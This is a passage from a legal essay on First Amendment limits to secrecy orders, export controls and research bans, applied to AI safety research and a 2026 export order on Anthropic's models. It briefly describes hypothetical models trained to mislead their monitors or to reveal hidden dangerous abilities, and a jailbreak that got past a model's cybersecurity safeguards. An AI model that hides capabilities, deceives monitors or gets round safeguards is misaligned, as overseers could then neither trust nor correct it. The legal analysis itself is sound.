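White and Justice Thurgood Marshall also stressed that Congress had never authorised such an injunction. Marshall pointed out that Congress had rejected proposals in 1917 and 1957 that would have made this kind of publication a crime. Stewart, too, noted that the government was not relying on any specific law. Six justices, including the three dissenters, thus either accepted the ban or pointed to the missing statute. White added that he would readily uphold criminal convictions on facts that could not justify an injunction. A laboratory that defeats an injunction may therefore still face prosecution once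 it publishes.

### The hydrogen bomb article

For nuclear weapons, Congress had already passed the kind of statute that the government lacked in 1971. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy, unless officials have declassified it. This "Restricted Data" includes data produced by private citizens, so a physicist's own idea for a bomb is secret from the moment she has it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Disclosing Restricted Data is a crime if the person has reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and the government can ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

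The government used this power against *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for it on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editors believed that secrecy about the bomb gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of the debate. According to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked officials to check its accuracy. They decided that much of it was Restricted Data, and on 2 March they offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine's lawyer replied on 7 March that it would publish unless a court intervened. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

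The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find the information in public sources. Hans Bethe, a leading nuclear physicist, said in a sworn statement for the government that the design concepts did not appear in the public literature. Warren agreed with Bethe and granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

He conceded that the article was probably not a "do-it yourself" guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one faster. As an example, he described French physicists in the 1930s who had not fully accounted for neutrons from one fission causing further fissions, an oversight nobody noticed for about a year.

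Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would seriously infringe its rights, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly let it publish, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

That comparison would justify a ban whenever the feared harm is large enough, however unlikely it is, though it is hard to resist when the subject is a hydrogen bomb. Warren believed that the case also met Stewart's test, because publication would speed up other countries' weapons programmes. But a country that saved time would still have to build the bomb and then decide to use it, so the damage would be far from direct and immediate. The ruling also relies heavily on "could", the word Brennan had objected to.

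The injunction was already losing its purpose during the lawsuit. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found highly technical reports on hydrogen bombs that were publicly available in the library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The government reclassified the reports and closed the library. Warren answered the magazine's request to lift the injunction with a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read. Physicists at another government laboratory had written to Senator John Glenn listing public sources for the supposed secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it.

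Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government dropped the case after another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a further letter with sources on the bomb's development. No higher court reviewed the injunction, so other judges don't have to follow it. It kept one magazine from publishing the information for about six months, while other people assembled it without much trouble. By suing, officials also confirmed to every foreign government that Morland's description was broadly right.

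The Federation of American Scientists, a group founded by atomic scientists, predicted in a brief to Warren that similar disputes would arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. It said these technologies might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish, while also raising questions that the public needed to discuss. It urged the parties to settle out of court. Warren offered the parties a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives led by a lawyer or retired judge, but they did not agree to it.

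### The order against George Davida

The government can forbid an inventor who has applied for a patent to disclose the invention, without a judge's approval. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an application secret if a defence agency asks it to. Rene Tegtmeyer, the assistant commissioner for patents, explained the procedure at hearings in 1980, recorded in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981). His staff screened every application and showed the agencies any that might affect national security. When an agency wanted an order, the office issued it, a role he called "basically ministerial". In fiscal 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, passed 4,829 to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of those orders, 200 covered applications that already carried classification markings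 and 43 covered applications that did not.

George Davida, the computer scientist who later dissented from the 1981 report on voluntary review of cryptography papers, received such an order in 1978. The University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee had applied in October 1977 for a patent on an encryption device he had invented. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the office did not justify the order, set an end date or mention any way to appeal.

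A copy of what is evidently the same order survives with a letter by the university's patent counsel (Bremer, 1978, *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*). The order covered every unpublished detail of the invention. Anyone bound by it had to warn the Americans who had already seen the device. They also had to give the Patent Office the name of any foreigner who had seen it, without telling the foreigner about the order.

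Bremer wrote that applicants could petition to have an order lifted, usually by showing that too much of the subject was already public for secrecy to make sense. The university's administrators worked through other channels instead. The press reported the protests widely, and the office withdrew the order in June 1978. Three engineers in Seattle had received a secrecy order on a cheap voice scrambler, which was not lifted until October. Publicity probably helped in both cases, but inventors who fully obey their orders are unlikely to attract much.

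The order rested on a finding that disclosure "might be detrimental to the national security", which is far below Stewart's standard. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the First Amendment allows such an order. The government's best argument is that nobody has to apply for a patent, so secrecy is a condition of seeking a valuable benefit. That is a good reason to withhold the patent but a much weaker one to stop a professor from discussing his own work, especially as nothing in the order let him end it by withdrawing his application.

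The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024, up from 5,520 ten years earlier, and notes that they can cover inventions made entirely with private money. Some only restrict exports, while others forbid all disclosure. Two inventors who sought compensation from the Air Force for a secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015.

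### Proposals to classify AI research

Some people worried about catastrophic AI risk want a secrecy rule for AI research modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, who work at two organisations concerned with that risk, think classification is sound policy but expect it to face difficulty in court. Their doubts are more persuasive because they support the policy.

Mark and Scher start from the First Amendment's protection of research, which is strongest in universities and perhaps weaker in companies. Classifying research does not by itself stop anyone from publishing it, as the Pentagon Papers case showed, so the government would have to enforce the classification by forbidding publication, which is a classic prior restraint. Officials would then have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm with hard evidence. In the nuclear case they could point to what the bomb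 had done, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there was no comparable evidence for AI. They also conclude that no agency has the authority to classify AI research, so Congress would have to grant it.

Legal protection for research as speech is secure for a paper that explains an idea to other scientists, but less secure for software and model weights. *Bernstein*, a case about exporting encryption code, only partly settled whether those are protected.

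Whether enforcement would be a prior restraint depends on how Congress wrote the law. Mark and Scher are surely right that it would be if researchers needed official permission to publish, or if the government asked for injunctions. Congress could instead make it a crime to disclose certain AI methods and leave the government to prosecute afterwards. A court would then probably apply strict scrutiny, which is demanding but does not require proof of immediate harm. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without asking whether an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher use the case to defend a licensing scheme for AI models, but the government could also use it to defend a criminal secrecy law. The comparison is imperfect because the people in *Holder* wanted to work directly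 with the groups, whereas a scientist who publishes a paper addresses everyone.

The evidence that Mark and Scher ask for would not be enough on its own to persuade a court to block publication. In the *Progressive* case, the parties agreed that hydrogen bombs destroy cities but disagreed about how much one article would add to what other countries could already learn. A court considering an AI paper would similarly want to know what the paper adds to earlier work, who could use it and how soon. The weaknesses that AI companies found in internet encryption in 2026 would give officials more concrete evidence than they had a year earlier. But federal offices also announced that there was no "immediate and widespread threat", and a defendant would quote that statement.

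### Can a general method be dangerous enough?

Most AI safety papers describe methods, which are harder to use for harm than a ship's sailing date. An enemy who learns the date needs no further information. Someone who reads about a general way to make a model reveal hidden abilities still has to find a suitable model, apply the method, get something dangerous out of it and use it. Each step depends on a choice by someone other than the author, and many readers will use the method to make models safer. The harm from publishing may be irreparable, since nobody can recall a paper, but it will rarely be direct or immediate.

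Warren accepted that ideas could be restrained as well as facts. But the ideas in Morland's article had one application, a weapon that only governments could build and whose destructive power everyone understood. A method for testing AI models has many uses, and even its author may not know which is the most dangerous.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that this standard was made for newspapers and does not suit research. If officials must wait until a paper would surely cause a disaster, they will always act too late on a discovery that makes it easier for thousands of people to cause one. This point has some force, and Brennan himself allowed that a court could suppress, even in peacetime, information that "would set in motion a nuclear holocaust". But a looser test would cover a huge amount of ordinary work, because almost any advance in AI could help somebody do harm. Mark and Scher admit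 that AI secrets would be much harder to keep than nuclear ones, because computer scientists share methods quickly and can often rediscover them without rare materials.

The government's case for banning publication is stronger when a paper is more specific. Exact instructions that make a widely used model produce a working attack today look more like the sailing date of a troopship, which the Supreme Court said in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) a government could stop from being published. If the developer can fix the model in a month, the need for secrecy ends then too.

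### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court used it to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from shifting power generation away from coal. A secrecy rule for one of the largest industries in the world would presumably qualify. They argue that the Defense Production Act doesn't authorise such a rule either, because its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence. Under the executive order on ordinary classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, which leaves out most private research.

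A judge might think that the major questions doctrine has less force in national security cases. The president would still have to overcome the Pentagon Papers case, where several justices objected to a ban that Congress had not authorised. The lack of authorisation is therefore the strongest part of Mark and Scher's argument. But an act of Congress would not settle the constitutional question, since Justice Stewart expected courts to review any such law.

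The law would be difficult to draft. The Atomic Energy Act could refer to "atomic weapons" without covering most of physics. A law on "all data concerning the design of advanced AI" would cover much of the work in a university's computer science department, while a narrow list of dangerous methods would soon be out of date. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the new agency from the usual rulemaking procedures, some of which can take 208 days. The exemption would help the agency keep up with the technology, but it would also remove the public comment that might catch an overbroad definition before it stopped anyone from publishing.

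### Licensing with a deadline

A government could also make researchers submit papers for review and promise them a quick answer. The leading case on this kind of system is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a Baltimore cinema manager who showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted the film would have passed. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because an exhibitor whose film the censors refused had to start a lawsuit himself and might wait months for a ruling.

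Under *Freedman*, officials who review speech in advance must decide within a short, fixed time. If they want to refuse permission, they must go to court themselves and prove their case, and the court must rule promptly. Mark and Scher add, from related cases, that the law must set clear standards for approval. The order against Davida met almost none of these requirements. No judge approved it, it had no end date, and the university had to show that it should be lifted.

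A flat ban closes off a whole category of research, and an author who thinks her paper is harmless has to challenge the law or risk prosecution to publish it. Under a licensing system, every author in the field has to wait, including those with nothing dangerous to report, but each paper gets its own decision by a known date.

Even a fast licensing system for scientific papers would not let officials block anything that a court could not ban, and the wait itself might be unconstitutional. Brennan, who wrote the *Freedman* opinion, refused to apply it to the Pentagon Papers. He explained that *Freedman* dealt with obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect, whereas the newspapers clearly had a right to publish unless an overwhelming national interest justified a delay. He objected even to the temporary orders that held up publication while the courts considered the case. Mark and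 Scher apply *Freedman* to the release of AI models, where it fits better, partly because weights may not be speech.

Review with a deadline has worked on a small scale. When the NSF funded Leonard Adleman's cryptography research in December 1980, it required him to hold back results that might need classification for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology objected to similar wording for his colleague Ronald Rivest and negotiated a change. By 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the voluntary system recommended by the American Council on Education's study group, Wallerstein reports. The NSA had concerns about two and reached an agreement with both authors.

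Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy this. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the NSA understood the subject as well as they did. AI research is much larger, and no agency could read all of it in 60 days. A licensing system would have to cover a small, well-defined set of papers, or its officials would miss their deadlines and have to allow publication.

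### The laboratory's paper

Suppose the deception laboratory finds a training method that makes models reveal abilities they normally hide. The staff try it on a popular model whose developer has reported that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. After the training, the model gives what looks like useful help. The staff write a paper that includes the method, their measurements and some of the model's answers.

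If Congress passed an outright ban on publishing ways to elicit dangerous capabilities, the government would ask for an injunction under it. It would argue, as Warren did, that wrongly allowing publication could kill many people, while wrongly blocking it could be corrected. The laboratory would reply that a reader would still need biological materials, equipment and skill to do harm, and that other testers need the method to find the same flaw in other models. Under Stewart's test, the laboratory should win the right to publish the method and the measurements.

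The government would probably have a stronger case for suppressing the model's answers. They are specific, they add little for other safety researchers, and an expert witness could tell the judge what each one would let a reader do. The Department of Energy asked *The Progressive* only to remove the technical passages, and officials here could make the same offer. Warren believed the public could debate nuclear weapons without the details of their design. Safety researchers do need technical details, but from this paper they need only the details of the method. The staff would be wise to leave the answers out before officials ask.

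A licensing system would probably lead to a similar result with less drama. The laboratory would submit its paper, and officials would have perhaps thirty days to clear it or persuade a judge to stop it. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it could use that time to fix the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation, so a short delay would achieve little and the government would have to ask for a long one, which is harder to justify. The laboratory could still challenge the requirement to submit papers at all, arguing that it makes everyone in the field wait because of a few dangerous results.

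The university could also accidentally make it much easier for the government to block publication by applying for a patent on the method before the paper comes out. A defence agency could then obtain a secrecy order without going to court if it believed disclosure might harm national security. The laboratory can largely avoid this by publishing first, since American law generally gives inventors a year after publication to apply for a patent.

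## Export controls on papers, code and model weights

American law can treat a professor as an exporter when she emails a file to a colleague in Toronto or shows it to a Canadian student in her own office. If the file contains controlled technology, she may need a government licence for either. The officials who wrote these rules mostly had machine tools and microchips in mind rather than speech, but refusing a licence for an explanation or a program stops one person from sharing it with another.

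The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items that need a licence for export to particular countries. Most other items can go to most places without one, but they usually remain subject to the regulations, so officials can impose a licence requirement later. They can do this for a single company by sending it a private notice called an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security.

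The Canadian student comes under the rule on "deemed exports". BIS defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which computers run. U.S. citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

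A release can happen without a file being transferred. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for its staff, lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among the ways to make a deemed export. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, recalled that the Biden administration exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on American business.

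### What the rules leave out

Two exclusions keep most university research outside this system. The first, in BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers unclassified technology or software once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Subscriptions, open libraries, unlimited distribution at a conference and posting on a public website all count. Authors who mean to publish a manuscript can also send it to foreign co-authors, reviewers and conference organisers beforehand.

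The fundamental research exclusion protects unpublished technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines such research much as President Reagan's 1985 directive did, but adds mathematics. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

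A sponsor may still review a draft to remove confidential information it supplied, or to protect patent rights if the review delays publication only temporarily. If the researchers accept other limits on publication, they lose the exclusion until those limits end. Voluntary government review is less of a problem, because the work counts as intended for publication once the researchers release it in line with the review.

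The exclusion covers the results of research, but Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns staff that equipment, software and proprietary information they receive for a project do not automatically qualify. Researchers can also lose the exclusion by choosing to keep a result restricted. That result then becomes subject to the regulations if it is the kind of thing the regulations cover.

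Limiting export control to unpublished information suits a company guarding a trade secret, but it has an odd effect on AI safety research. A dangerous method is exempt if a researcher posts it online, but still controlled if a more careful researcher shares it only with trusted groups. Export law makes no separate provision for findings withheld because they might hurt people.

### Four items from one project

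Suppose the deception laboratory trains a small model to mislead its monitors. The laboratory now has a paper, the training code and the model's weights, and its director plans to give a private talk to a new doctoral student from India.

The paper is the simplest case. Because the staff intend to publish it, the draft is excluded from the export regulations, and the director can email it to Toronto without a licence. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms that the exclusion holds even if no journal accepts the paper. If a sponsor can veto publication, the draft becomes subject to the regulations, although it may still not need a licence.

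The training code gets the same treatment if the laboratory puts it on a public website. But the staff should check it for encryption routines, because published encryption software can stay subject to the regulations unless it meets further conditions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2018). Under a later edition, files posted online that are "ready for insertion" into a machine that makes guns also stay subject to the regulations. Commerce controls these files because of what a machine can do with them, and it could try to write a similar rule for weights.

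Weights that anyone can download should count as published. If the laboratory sends them only to six vetted groups that agree not to pass them on, they are probably subject to the regulations. Even then, the staff probably wouldn't need a licence to send them to most countries today. In January 2025 BIS added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models to its list. The control excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to King & Spalding, so it would never have covered a small research model. The Trump administration declined to enforce the control, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

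Whether export controls apply to the talk depends on its content. If the director describes results that the group will publish, the fundamental research exclusion covers them, even though the student is Indian and the talk is behind closed doors. If a company has lent the laboratory an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and the director explains how that model works, he may be releasing technology to India. Whether he needs a licence then depends on whether the technology is on the control list or the company has received a letter about it. The talk would not count as a release to India if the student were a permanent resident.

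### Courts on source code

Officials can narrow these exclusions because they are regulations. A researcher who wants firmer protection has to argue that sharing the item is speech, and most of the case law on that question comes from 1990s disputes over computer code.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. At the time, the US government classed strong encryption as a munition, so he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first or face civil and criminal penalties, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*. He sued in 1995. Officials conceded that he could publish his paper explaining the program, but not the program itself. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech. The Clinton administration then moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's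 less strict list, which still required licences.

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. She therefore treated the licensing rule as a prior restraint and found that it lacked the required safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, an applicant's internal appeal had no firm deadline, and no court could review the refusal. She limited the ruling to source code and stressed that much software expresses nothing. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption code was more like a machine than an essay because people mainly use it to encrypt things.

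The Ninth Circuit withdrew that 1999 opinion a few months later, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. Commerce loosened its rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and the case ended without a final appellate ruling. EFF, the digital rights group that fought the encryption rules in court, still credits the litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech". The litigation did spread that idea, but the withdrawn opinion, which contained the most forceful statement of it, no longer binds any court. Later summaries often present the opinion as settled law.

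*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a stronger precedent for treating code as speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing the code but needed a licence to export the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an "expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. They did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and sent the case back because the department had changed the rules. They told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that its rule serves a substantial interest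 without restricting much more speech than necessary.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much the government can still restrict under that test. Eric Corley's hacker magazine had posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, and eight film studios sued under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech, even as object code, because programmers can learn from it. But it upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it. The judges reasoned that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock a film in a few clicks, whatever the code might also teach a reader.

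Under *Junger*, an AI researcher's training code is protected speech, but under *Corley* that protection may be weak if the code does something harmful as soon as anyone runs it. The studios in *Corley*, however, had to win in court before the ban became final, whereas a licensing rule stops the author from publishing before any court has ruled. Fletcher's concern about safeguards is therefore the best argument against export licensing, even though her opinion has no legal force.

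Courts seldom decide these cases on the merits. The Second Circuit (2020) dismissed a constitutional challenge to the separate rules on arms exports after concluding that the plaintiff's planned activity needed no licence. The ruling helped that plaintiff, but the next researcher has to bring a new challenge.

### Are model weights speech?

Weights are harder to classify than code because hardly anyone reads them. A large model consists of billions of numbers, and even its developers can't tell what it will do by reading them. One contributor to Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, argues that the code cases do not extend to weights because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions".

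Model weights could count as speech even if people cannot read them. The *Corley* court treated object code as speech, though few people can read it, and researchers do learn from weights. They look inside models for signs of deception, and the deception laboratory shares its weights so that other groups can check its claims. But researchers also learn from virus samples, and mailing one to a colleague is not considered speech, so the fact that researchers learn from weights is not enough to make them speech.

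Another Lawfare contributor takes the opposite view, describing language models as models of expressive activity with a clear claim to count as "pure speech", so that the government would have to meet strict scrutiny to restrict them. The contributor admits that this is contestable. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to look for test cases that would establish the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI as protected expression. He thinks it should matter a good deal that the technology is a large *language* model. But something built from speech need not express anything itself. A developer who publishes weights has usually not chosen, or even predicted, most of what people will get the model to write.

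Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position, treating AI systems as tools that people use to express themselves or for other purposes, such as designing proteins. Tools of expression get some protection, though less than speech itself. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, although neither is speech. On this view, a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would fail, while a law aimed at models that help people build weapons might well survive. Courts seem most likely to adopt this position because, like *Corley*, it considers what the government is trying to stop.

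Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless. The safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case, would be an obvious starting point, such as making officials go to court if they want to refuse a licence. These protections would slow the government somewhat and require it to explain technical dangers to judges, but they would make a later ruling that weights are speech less likely to invalidate the whole system.

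Export controls on model weights would have most of their effect before publication. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The government's most ambitious use of export law on AI did not involve publication or, for most people affected, any transfer of weights. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards that diverted questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at hacking, only to selected organisations.

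Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. He required a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

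Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two provisions Lutnick relied on. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision is a poor fit for a requirement that also covered British hospitals and Canadian law firms.

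The larger problem is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code, and companies have relied on that advice. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS also wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. Fable users get answers to their questions without seeing the weights or the code. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

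Commerce could reply that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers to enormous numbers of questions, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has complained about. The deemed-export rule weakens that reply, because it excludes object code even though engineers can work back from object code to source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers a better argument for Commerce. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be "technology", because it is information needed to develop a controlled item. That could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers. It would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

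### The jailbreak and the case for the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the source. Anthropic said that the method consisted essentially of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company added that if recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak became the general standard, it would halt new releases across the industry.

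David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, defended the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic then refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the flaw made a cyberweapon operable, and he described the export control as a reluctant last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety. He denied that the order had anything to do with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon.

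If Sacks is right about the danger, speed mattered, which was a reason to use an is-informed letter, since it takes effect at once. But the demonstration seems to have shown something much less dangerous than a weapon. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who saw Amazon's findings, wrote in a blog post that they involved prompts designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the model had written proofs of concept, which are short demonstrations that a flaw is real. Security teams use them when they repair software, but attackers can use them too, so the concern had some basis. The government has never published evidence of a greater danger.

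Critics suspected that the government was retaliating against Anthropic. The main reason given in Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* is the timing, after months of conflict with the company. Brown also asks why a model too dangerous for any Canadian should be safe for every American. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because export law covers only foreigners, and officials may have used the most readily available tool. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, weakened the government's defence by celebrating online that his department had already thrown Anthropic out. But officials also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers, which is hard to explain as a grudge against Anthropic.

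### Effects on security research

The order hurt people who look for security flaws to fix them. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the administration to reverse it. He told Axios that officials had set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". Moussouris thought no fix could stop the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders. If she is right, a company that fears another order will be tempted to remove the ability altogether, while attackers keep whatever tools they have.

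Some National Security Agency analysts also lost access to the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. Rozenshtein noted that a control on foreign employees could shut out some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

Free-speech groups made a different objection. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) described the controls as a prior restraint or a licensing system for "expressive systems". A court would have to accept that running a model is expression, which is uncertain. If it did, the order would look very weak because it had no end date, no licensing criteria and no stated reason.

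Members of Congress from both parties asked about procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four of them asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for controls on emerging technology. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that such a letter did not require one. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the model's risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

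### How the order ended

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he ended the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 18 days after it began. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Later that month Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reported, and nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

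One customer, the software company Legion LegalTech, which has staff in Canada, sued and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. So no judge has ruled on whether asking a model a question is an export.

Commerce can still send such a letter to another company. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had rejected mandatory licensing and invited developers to show the government their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not come forward.

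## Bans on the research itself

A ban on research forbids the experiment itself, whereas a secrecy rule lets scientists run it but not describe it. Congress could make it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size, or to train one to deceive people, while leaving everyone free to write about such models. The ban would still prevent papers that depend on the results of those experiments.

The difference between banning research and banning its publication matters most to people who did not break the law themselves. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a radio host broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call between two union negotiators. He had no part in the recording, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected him. By the same reasoning, if a British group lawfully trained a deceptive model and published its findings, an American journal could print them even if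 the experiment would have been a crime in the United States. The Court might not protect an American laboratory that broke the law and then published its results, since the host's innocence was part of the reason he won.

### Rules on conduct that also burden expression

The Supreme Court's test for such rules comes from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a South Boston courthouse in 1966 to persuade others to oppose the Vietnam War, as the free-speech group FIRE recounts. Destroying a draft card was a federal crime. The Court upheld his conviction because the government was punishing him for destroying the card, whatever he meant by it. A rule on conduct that also burdens expression is valid if it meets four requirements:

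1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial government interest.
3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression.
4. The rule restricts expression no more than the interest requires.

Courts apply the fourth requirement loosely, usually accepting a rule if the government would achieve less without it. Many cases depend on the third. In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court overturned a man's conviction for burning an American flag at a protest, because Texas wanted to protect what the flag stood for. The draft authorities, by contrast, had wanted people to keep their cards because this mattered for running the draft even when nobody was protesting.

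O'Brien also pointed out that some members of Congress had passed the law to stop protesters. The Court held that legislators' motives were not a reason to strike down an otherwise valid statute. A laboratory that challenged an act of Congress would therefore get less help from legislators' hostile speeches than the University of California researchers got from the agencies' admissions about the cancelled grants.

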